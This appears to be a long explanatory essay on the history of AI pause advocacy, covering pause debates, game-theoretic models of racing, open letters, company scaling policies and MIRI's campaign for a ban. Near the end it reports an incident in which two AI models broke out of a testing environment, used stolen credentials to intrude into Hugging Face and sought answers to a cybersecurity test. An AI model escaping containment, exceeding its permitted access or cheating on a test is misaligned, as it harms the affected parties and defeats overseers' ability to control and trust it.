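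Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) was the most drastic work of the period. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial technologies) and some grey ones (harmful or mixed), but no black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. His example was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be hopeless, and persuading almost everyone not to use such a bomb would not be enough, because among billions of people a few still would.

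In that position, preventive policing would have to stop nearly any individual before they acted. As an illustration, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He did not recommend building this system and acknowledged that it could make a tyranny permanent. The argument applies to AI only if a small group can build a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, without a huge data centre.

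### Did safety research feed the race?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who took part in the LessWrong community from 2012 to about 2016, argued in 2025 that the movement had caused much of what it feared. He said it had inspired the founders of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by persuading people that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico meeting and helped found OpenAI eleven months later, which gives his argument some support but does not prove that they got the idea there.

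A second version of the charge is about methods and staff. The blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent learning from human feedback as an alignment technique, and that it proved essential for useful chatbots. People from the same circles also worked out how predictably language models improve with more computing power, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for a single model, while many colleagues doubted that it would work. He later left to co-found Anthropic, which also joined the race.

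The usual reply, which henryaj concedes may be right, is that all this would have happened anyway. Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017, chips were improving, and the first company to build a working chatbot stood to make a great deal of money. Someone else would almost certainly have tried a larger model. But this only rebuts the claim that there would otherwise have been no race. If safety researchers brought the race forward by two or three years, they lost as much time as many proposed pauses would gain. Hao's account of the doubters at OpenAI makes an effect of that size plausible, though nobody can measure it. The charge is weaker against the rest of the field, since work such as proving theorems about self-reference has had no commercial use in chatbots.

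### What the technical work achieved

Learning from human feedback is the field's most widely used result, and it makes models more helpful and easier to direct. Researchers were less satisfied with their progress on aligning superintelligence. Soares wrote in 2020 that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By the time it turned to policy, MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent extinction.

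Others disagreed about how bad the record was. In a discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay, one participant doubted that ten years of work on the basic theory had covered even a tenth of what was needed, and guessed that he would have a 25% chance of success if he had a century to build up the field himself. Another listed advances, including a better understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought that all the money spent on AI safety in twenty years came to less than the annual budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion). For so small a field the progress was good, and it would have been reassuring if anyone had expected to have a hundred years.

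Early in 2026 an AI safety researcher wrote that the community had not already lost, but was less confident of this than two years before. The researcher said that none of the ambitious programmes had been a major success, including the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks and the plan to build AI scientists that do not act as agents. The researcher also estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, and concluded that the community hardly existed independently of the company. One reader called this an exaggeration, since many other organisations do safety work. Another said that outsiders struggle because the most worrying behaviour does not appear in small models, and the companies that own the large ones publish their findings late or not at all.

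## Why did so few people argue for a pause before 2022?

Alignment research grew from one small institute to a field of several hundred people, but before 2022 hardly anyone in it campaigned to slow or stop AI development. In a forum discussion, probably in late 2025, Wei Dai wrote that for about twenty years the field had been "almost fully united" behind trying to build a safe superintelligence and had not bothered trying to coordinate a pause. He found this lack of disagreement remarkable, and was just as surprised that nobody seemed to have looked into it.

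Dai dated the end of the period to April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced in his post "Death with Dignity" that he no longer expected humanity to survive. Apart from his own posts, the closest thing Dai found to earlier support for a pause was Tomasik's lukewarm 2013 essay on international cooperation. Dai had also searched with AI tools, but he did not fully trust the result because he may have used the wrong keywords and some old material may have vanished from the web.

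### How well the claim holds up

Other readers found few exceptions. One had asked the same question in January 2025, and the earliest advocate they had found was an anonymous participant in a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, who only asked questions. "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like" followed in April 2022, and Katja Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022) in December. Another reader proposed Yudkowsky's 2017 description of an adequate AGI project as MIRI's first statement in favour of a pause. The description is a poor fit, because Yudkowsky wanted the project to build an AGI and use it to stop everyone else. Someone else recalled arguing in 2020 that nobody should build a technology that could end humanity until they had proved it safe, and finding little support among effective altruists or on LessWrong.

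The mailing lists contain better examples. In 2001 Leitl asked for a delay until people were ready, which was effectively a pause. In 2003 Hibbard proposed a legal limit on computing power and wanted a public movement to support it. Both men regularly took part in the debate, and Yudkowsky answered both at length.

Some philosophers had also made a case for delay in theory. In 2003 Bostrom considered how long a delay in technology would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk, if all future people count equally. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, which would justify a delay of ten million years. Ord later argued that humanity should go through a "long reflection" before irreversible projects such as AGI, and MacAskill suggested that this might last a million years.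 None of them demanded a delay from the people building AI.

People repeatedly mentioned and analysed a pause, and a few individuals recommended one in emails and forum posts, but nobody organised for one. Dai's claim therefore holds for organised advocacy. But Dai overstates how many people wanted to build a safe superintelligence when he says nearly everyone did. Hibbard and the later governance researchers had other priorities, and many technical researchers after 2015 were trying to make other people's systems safe.

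One reader asked Dai what a pause could have meant before there was a race. Most campaigners now want to halt development at about its present level, and in 2008 there was no dangerous level to stop at. Dai replied that people could have prepared by admitting that alignment research might fail, discouraging plans to build a world-changing AI without wide consent, warning AI researchers earlier, and raising money and building institutions for a future pause. The reader answered that Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute had done several of these things, and that a pre-emptive ban made no sense.

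Dai seems right about preparation. MIRI's staff drafted a treaty in 2025, and a few people could have begun much of that work ten years earlier for the cost of their salaries. Inspection methods and legal precedents take years to study, and that work can start before a race does.

### What held people back

Dai's readers and other writers have offered several explanations for the silence. More than one could be true, but each predicts something about who would have kept quiet and when.

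Many early writers expected AI to need little computing power, which would have made a halt almost impossible to enforce. One of Dai's readers thought Yudkowsky had assumed that thousands of groups could start AGI projects. If building an AGI were as easy as setting up a drug cartel, nobody could prevent it, and the best hope was that a good group would build one first.

If this explanation is right, people who expected AI to need huge machines should have been more willing to restrict it. Hibbard, who expected $5 billion computers, fits this pattern. But support for a pause should have grown after 2018, when OpenAI published figures showing how fast the largest training runs were growing. Researchers began to study how governments could monitor computing power, but it was another four years before anyone in the field made a prominent case for slowing down. The explanation works much better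 for the 2000s than for the years just before 2022.

A hard takeoff would also have made a pause pointless, because people would have had no time to act between the first alarming AI and superintelligence. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that most people would not believe AGI was near until an AI seemed smart in conversation, and that by then it would already be an AGI. People have since talked to capable chatbots for years without anyone building a superintelligence, and those years made a pause easy to imagine.

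Paul Christiano, who was prominent on LessWrong, did not expect a hard takeoff, and more and more safety researchers came to share his views during the 2010s, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them started a campaign for a pause. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it first appears, because someone who expects a slow takeoff can reasonably plan to slow down later, when the danger is visible and governments are paying attention. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI was a plan of this kind. Expecting a slow takeoff explains why people did not demand a halt in 2016, but not why they did so little to prepare for one.

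Fear of publicity is a weaker explanation. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 because it feared speeding up AI, and a campaign for an international pause would have drawn governments' attention to the technology. But the same fear should also have stopped people from warning about the danger in public, yet Bostrom published a bestseller about superintelligence in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute collected thousands of signatures for an open letter on AI in 2015. The explanation is stronger for the years after 2015, because OpenAI's founding gave people a reason to think that warnings about AI had encouraged someone to build it.

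### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

Another possible reason is that worldwide coordination seemed hopeless, and there is evidence for this from the time. In November 2021 MIRI published "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions", an edited chat with mostly anonymous participants. One of them asked whether Yudkowsky's grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties.

Yudkowsky said the problem was technical. He thought that even if the social situation improved enormously, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. Several major governments could not stop it either if they "aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things". The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could not agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering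 a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that.

So Yudkowsky had considered stopping AI by controlling computers in some detail, and had dismissed the idea. He called the problem technical because he treated the world's ability to cooperate as more or less fixed and looked for progress elsewhere. Someone who treated progress on alignment as fixed would have called the same problem one of coordination. By 2021 Yudkowsky considered both kinds of progress extremely unlikely, so his pessimism about politics cannot by itself explain why he had spent twenty years on alignment.

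Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about changing what researchers admire. In July 2021, an acquaintance told him it would help if people were embarrassed to work on making AI more capable (or perhaps on making viruses more dangerous; the acquaintance was not sure which they had discussed). He replied that human psychology does not work that way. The acquaintance later disagreed, arguing that scientists already find genetically engineering humans embarrassing, when they could easily have come to find it exciting.

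The pessimism about governments had some basis. According to a commenter on Grace's essay, President Obama asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* near the end of his term and decided the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. If hopelessness was the main obstacle, evidence that governments would act on AI should have changed people's minds. Several people cited the American restrictions on chip exports in October 2022 as such evidence. But the first arguments for slowing down had appeared that spring, so something else must have started the change.

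### Hopes for AI and ties to companies

Many people in the field wanted superintelligence for its benefits, as Grace heard directly. A delay of a few decades would matter little to later generations, but someone alive now might die just before AI could have cured ageing. People who loved technology also found it painful to appear to side with the Luddites, and some found creating minds too interesting to give up.

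Others made a less personal version of this argument. The philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote in 2015 that advanced AI could help protect against other global catastrophes, so speeding it up might reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly about nanotechnology in 2001.

This explanation fits the Extropians well. But it also implies that people who cared mainly about distant generations would have supported a pause, since by Bostrom's arithmetic they should have accepted almost any delay that made AI safer. Effective altruism had many such people, and they did not campaign for a pause either. Hopes for AI also changed little in 2022, so they cannot explain the timing. Those hopes probably made it easier for people to accept the other arguments without checking them.

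Safety researchers also depended on AI companies for jobs, access and goodwill. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed this in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" in August 2022. As Grace summarises his points, a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the friendliest companies, and worldwide coordination looked extremely difficult. A slowdown would also mean "defecting" against AI developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose friendship helped get their companies to take safety seriously. Alexander also noted that many people who worried about AI had gone on to work at or run such companies.

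There were also financial ties. One investor in Anthropic, who also funds AI safety, later described a policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, and accepted that the policy's critics had a fair point. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

Dependence on AI companies can't have started the silence, which began at least ten years before the companies did. When Yudkowsky rejected a halt in 2001, no company was seriously trying to build AGI, so he had no friends at such companies to offend. MIRI, which depended on the companies less than most, was no keener on a pause in the late 2010s than researchers who worked for them. But the explanation fits the people who finally spoke up. The April 2022 post came from a pseudonymous writer, and Grace ran AI Impacts, a small research group outside the companies.

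Dai blamed founder effects. He thought Yudkowsky had persuaded the field from the start that its main plan should be to build a Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one, a plan Dai says he repeatedly argued against. If this explanation is right, the field should have changed its mind when Yudkowsky did. The two changes came at roughly the same time, but Yudkowsky's did not come first. In "Death with Dignity" Yudkowsky still wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He publicly demanded a worldwide halt only in 2023, after Grace's essay.

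In April 2022, Yudkowsky told everyone that the main plan had failed. People who had accepted his reasons for preferring technical work no longer had a promising alternative to a difficult pause. Some of them concluded before he did that a pause was worth reconsidering. This explains the timing better than any of the other accounts, although the growing abilities of AI models must have contributed.

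Some people probably supported stopping AI but didn't say so publicly. A critic later described people as commonly reasoning that stopping AGI progress would be great but is infeasible, and that anyone who asks for it will lose credibility on feasible measures. The critic called this a form of lying. When many people reason this way, each sees no support for a halt and stays silent, so the group's public position can change quickly once a few speak. Grace suspected something close to a taboo on the subject, and reported that people tended to move towards her view once she argued with them in person.

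### Grace's case for trying

The essay begins with an imaginary conversation. A group proposes to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, explaining that they are very smart and it might work. After fifteen years they give up. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, the group replies that they may be arrogant but they are not delusional. Grace thought the field took on enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as a reason to stop thinking. She tentatively thought people should slow AI down, but she mainly wanted them to consider it properly.

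She used "slowing down" to mean anything from a general fall in funding to a halt in one category of work until researchers were confident it was safe. She suspected that people pictured either terrorism or a utopian world agreement, and so overlooked ordinary measures. Researchers could refuse certain projects, funders could move money to safer work, companies could agree in advance on the conditions for pausing, and governments could restrict the supply of computing power.

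She also thought people greatly overestimate how unstoppable technology is. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939. Nobody was trying to cause this delay, and it happened even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The table lists some of her examples of valuable technologies that people held back for safety or ethical reasons, with an assessment of how closely each resembles AI.

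| Technology | What slowed it | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year | American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | A regulator can hold back something very valuable, but no rival state stood to gain power by going ahead |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Researchers organised a moratorium, then adopted rules that prohibited some experiments | The closest precedent for a pause, but it lasted less than a year |
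| Cloning and genetic modification of humans | Many countries restrict it without having agreed to do so together; China imprisoned a scientist who edited embryos | Countries gave up a possible advantage over rivals, but one that would take a generation to appear |
| Nuclear power | Regulation and public opposition | Several states kept building nuclear weapons |

These examples refute the claim that the world always builds whatever is profitable, but they give less reason to expect restraint between military rivals. A commenter pointed out that people had restricted nuclear energy's productive uses much more than its destructive ones. If AI went the same way, the world would lose many of its benefits and still get military systems designed to outwit an enemy. Another commenter noted that society can hold back something new, like genetically modified crops, more easily than something the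 whole economy already uses, like fossil fuels. This is an argument for acting early, and it implies that a pause is harder now than it would have been in 2022.

Grace also did not think coordination would require a miracle. She pointed out that almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because people know it would be bad for them. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, spreading good information might be much of what coordination requires. She mentioned a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of extinction, and guessed that persuading the ten most important company leaders would achieve a decent slowdown. She also objected when people said that "we" could not slow down because China would not, since they were planning on behalf of the United States. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, she argued, then China was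 in an excellent position to propose mutual restraint.

She thought a delay of even a year or two would be worthwhile. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny fraction of that time has to go into making AI safer. Governments change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 spread. A delay of one year might also lead people to agree to several more.

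### Whether AI is a race

The usual reply was that rivals would go ahead anyway. Grace answered with three two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so building is always the better choice. In what she called the suicide race, everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds, so neither player should build, regardless of what the other does. The third game has a 50% chance of each outcome.

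The three games are special cases of one. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. A player whose rival does not build expects

9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*

from building and 0 from holding back, so building pays only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival does build, building brings −1 − 10*p* and holding back brings −10, so building pays whenever *p* is below 90%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone | Neither builds | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds | Best choice |
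|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Hold back |

In the middle case, two players will both hold back if they trust each other and both build if they don't. Communication and inspection are therefore very useful, unlike in a pure arms race.

In these figures, extinction is no worse than losing everything to the rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at an extinction risk of about 8% instead of 45%. The 90% threshold does not change, because a player whose rival is building faces the catastrophe either way. A government that considers extinction much worse than losing therefore has more reason to seek an agreement, but no more reason to hold back without one.

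Grace also built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Half of that player's safety work helps the rival. Racing would leave the 7% risk in place whoever won. Working only on safety would lose the race but bring the rival halfway to a safe system. If the risk falls in proportion, that would cut it to about 3.5%, so the player does better by working on safety. Grace considered the models flawed, and used them only to show that the case for racing was far from obvious.

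Critics thought real decision-makers differed from her players. One wrote that officials and AI researchers expected much larger gains from AI than her games allow, and feared their rivals more. Another said that a company only ever decides whether to make an AI 1% better than the last one. The result is usually nicer pictures or better science, and nobody knows which step will be fatal. Even if 99 companies think the next step is too dangerous, the hundredth can take it unless somebody has the power to stop it. This seems to describe AI development better than any of the three games, and it is a reason to prefer an enforced limit to one that depends on good information alone.

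### The main objections to slowing down

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that a slowdown would help even if it were feasible, partly because he thought it would build up an overhang of unused chips and better algorithms. That overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

Suppose a pause lasts three years, chips become twice as good for the money every two years, and algorithms need a third as many operations each year. At the end, the same budget buys

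2^1.5 × 3^3 ≈ 76

times as much effective computing. Without a pause, developers would have covered that distance in smaller steps and might have noticed problems on the way.

The calculation assumes that a pause would not slow progress in chips or algorithms. But chip companies would invest less if their largest customers could not train bigger models, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. If chips did not improve at all and algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the jump would be about 3.4. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* expected progress to catch up only partially after a slowdown, which would still delay powerful AI. A government could also raise the limit gradually at the end of a pause.

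The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a mixed precedent for a pause. It effectively stopped countries from building new fleets of battleships for years. After the treaty system ended in 1936, the United States built only 10 battleships but 141 aircraft carriers, which had turned out to be far better weapons. The Second World War was the main cause of this burst of building.

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the overhang argument and wanted to develop AI's abilities as fast as possible, so that nothing would come as a surprise. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from Conjecture, a London AI company concerned with safety, replies that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10% should demand very strong evidence before speeding AI up, and that the overhang argument does not provide it. That seems right. Overhangs are instead a reason to design a pause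 carefully, and to limit hardware and research as well as training.

Shah also worried that restraint would mainly limit the more careful developers. The public might demand limits on companies that say they are building AGI, and those tend to be the companies with safety teams. A company that dismissed the idea of AGI could say it was only making powerful tools and carry on. A voluntary halt by one company or country has the same weakness. This is a strong objection to promises and badly drafted laws, but a compute cap applies to a training run whatever its owner calls it. The objection remains strong between countries, since only an agreement that covers the main rivals would answer it.

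Many people also feared losing the goodwill of AI researchers. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like science, jobs and cures. He thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is cooperative. She thought it was fair to say "we might get punished", but that calling restraint a betrayal implied that the companies had a moral right to endanger everyone. She added that the objection applied only to the safety community, and that billions of other people could ask for a slowdown without betraying anybody.

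Her answer is convincing about the ethics but less so about the tactics, because a safety researcher inside a company can lose influence whether or not the company is being reasonable. Her answer also suggests a division of labour in which people without such jobs do most of the campaigning.

Another objection to a pause is that alignment research needs capable models. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and treats the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, worked mostly on theory, and made poor progress. This shows that research suffers when there are no models to study, but a pause would leave researchers with all the existing models, which nobody had come close to understanding in 2022. Research on those models would presumably reach diminishing returns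 eventually, which would be a problem for a very long pause.

A subtler version of the argument is that if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and people can get only a limited amount of delay, they should save it for the last moment. Grace listed this among the arguments that might go either way. Its main weakness is that nobody knows when the last moment is. A government that has never slowed AI down may also be unable to do so at short notice, which is why some people preferred to spend the early years preparing.

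Shah also gave a personal reason. His time was limited, and he thought he could do more good by improving and applying alignment techniques than by trying to prevent AGI. Another commenter turned this into a general rule that people should always choose safety research if doubling its speed takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress. The rule assumes that research remains the better use of resources however much people have already put into it. In 2022, about 300 people did technical work and almost nobody worked for a slowdown, so the first few campaigners probably had more to contribute than the next few researchers. The reverse could also become true. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts to restrain AI but rejects the view that the safety community should more or less abandon technical work, even if alignment turns out to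 be difficult.

Some readers worried about how campaigning would affect the campaigners. Grace had argued that obstruction does not require much understanding, because even ignorant regulation slows things down. One reader thought this conflicted with her claim that opposing AGI is a choice between technologies and has nothing to do with Luddism, since obstruction without understanding would hinder useful AI too.

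A reader who had been hesitant about an early draft later called the essay one of the most important of 2022. Around the time it appeared, he and many others had begun trying to slow AI down. But he noticed that the arguments that won support were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and he thought these would justify opposing a lot of harmless technology. He was tempted to ally with the people who held them. He thought an alliance might even be a good idea, but doubted he could stay in one for long without adopting his allies' beliefs. By then he also feared that public campaigning had made it impossible to discuss the downsides calmly.

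## How did pausing AI become a public demand?

Grace wrote her December 2022 essay for people who already worried about AI. A few months later an open letter brought the idea of a pause to the general public, and by the end of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies wanted governments to help them slow down. They favoured deliberate pacing, a 2026 phrase for controlling how fast AI improves without stopping it, rather than the temporary halt demanded in the letter. The conditional pause falls between the two. It is a company's promise to stop if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready.

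### Two posts in April 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post in which he gave up on humanity's survival. The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was genuine. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), Yudkowsky thought alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He still wanted people to raise the log odds of survival, and to think of this as helping humanity die with more dignity.

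If *p* is the chance of survival, the log odds are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On a base-2 log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about 1 unit, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. Doubling a tiny chance therefore counts as a large achievement, even if everyone still almost certainly dies. Ladish objected only to the attitude, which he found depressing. He preferred to "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for playing as if the card you need is still in the deck.

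Yudkowsky tried to discourage the idea that expecting extinction entitles someone to try anything. He wrote that other people were fairly safe around him, because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he did not believe any such action would.

Later that month a pseudonymous writer made a more practical proposal. People who expected AI to kill everyone were on friendly terms with the laboratories building it, and the writer wanted them to try persuading the researchers there to stop. "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like" drew a comparison with Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which used many methods to gain time without relying on any of them to end the programme for good. A follow-up, "The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)", listed four approaches with an outside chance of success,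 including technical alignment, persuading much of the AI field to switch to safety work, and international cooperation to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

Few people read these posts. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people could soon see for themselves what a language model could do. MIRI later credited ChatGPT and similar developments with changing what many groups, including policymakers, were willing to discuss.

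### Six months or indefinitely

In the last week of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance, and would work with policymakers on new regulators and on tracking large amounts of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

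Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures at the launch, including Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. The total has since reached 31,810. Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only AI company leader to do so.

No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had registered a new AI company that same month, and he announced it publicly in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so six months without larger training runs might have made little difference to the company. The letter also gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". It did lead newspapers and parliaments to discuss a pause. It was also the first time an established organisation had used its staff and money to campaign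 for one, which is the fourth grade of seriousness.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, and make no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces.

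Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to destroy a large computing cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He answered that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, that all law ultimately rests on force, and that violence by individuals would achieve nothing. Like Bostrom's 2002 case for pre-emptive force, his argument depends on the attackers being right about the danger.

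The letter and Yudkowsky's article differed mainly on how long safety work would take. Six months is enough to write an auditing standard, but Yudkowsky thought learning to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone could easily take thirty years. In 2001 he had called relinquishment practically impossible, and he still did not expect it, writing that he and his partner would regard such a change of policy as a miracle.

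Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in California, published a statement that did not call for a pause. According to TIME, it was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who led OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it along with Hinton and hundreds of others. Some readers suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Most of the signatories were academics, so the charge did not apply to them, but it came up again whenever the companies asked for regulation.

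### PauseAI and the Pause Debate

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, and its members protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels that May. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and can control them democratically. The pause would have no fixed length, so in practice it could last as long as a ban. For the first time, supporters of a pause who were neither famous nor experts had an organization to join.

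In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum invited several writers to debate an AI pause. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests in the United States, wanted the safety community to appeal to the public because she thought it had spent too long trying to influence insiders. David Manheim, a policy researcher, described a moratorium on dangerous systems as one part of a larger set of international institutions, and said people needed to start building them before the danger was obvious.

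Matthew Barnett was more worried that a pause would never end. He argued that to keep one in force for decades, governments would have to suppress progress in hardware and algorithms everywhere, which might require something close to a world government. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment researchers need capable models to study, and she expected a pause to push development into countries with weaker safety standards.

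In a summary of the debate, Scott Alexander distinguished several proposals that people had been calling a pause. A simple pause stops everything for six months. A surgical pause comes late, when AI is good enough to help with alignment research but not yet dangerous. A regulatory pause lasts until developers can meet safety standards, and a total stop lasts indefinitely. Few contributors defended the simple pause, even though 30,000 people had signed a letter calling for one. The surgical pause makes the best use of a limited delay, but someone has to recognise the right moment and be able to stop then.

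### Promises to stop under certain conditions

AI companies preferred to decide for themselves when to pause. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels based on those used for biological laboratories. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic said it would pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its protections could handle, and resume once they were strong enough. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that graded dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons from "low" to "critical". In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

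This appealed to people who thought a general pause was premature, because a company does not have to stop while its models are harmless and has a reason to finish its safeguards early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued for a legal version, under which a laboratory that failed required tests would have to halt training until it passed. Until July 2026 he had opposed forcing all laboratories to slow down regardless of their test results.

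Companies' voluntary pause commitments changed some of their behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But the companies wrote the conditions, judged whether they had met them, and could change them. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that a halt by one company would help nobody if its rivals went ahead. Fear of competitors weakened these commitments, and it was also why people had wanted a binding pause.

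On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed testing environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the models used an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

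Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached OpenAI's "critical" tier, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. But it shut down and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in only parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

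OpenAI had shown that a leading company can stop some of its work after a frightening failure. The interruption was brief or limited enough that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, in early September. Around that time Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

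### A campaign for a ban

MIRI had stopped relying on the companies long before. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and in January 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priority, with technical research second. MIRI (2024) wanted international agreements that would halt frontier development "for a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward.

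Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argued that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly which goals a system will have. They also argued that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would die as a result. They wanted to ban anyone from keeping more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The draft agreement that MIRI staff published two months later allowed 16.

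In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, it had no deadline and applied only to AI far beyond any existing system, so people who liked existing chatbots could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures early on, and the number has since reached 134,015, more than four times that of the 2023 letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, but no head of an AI company had done so by the end of October.

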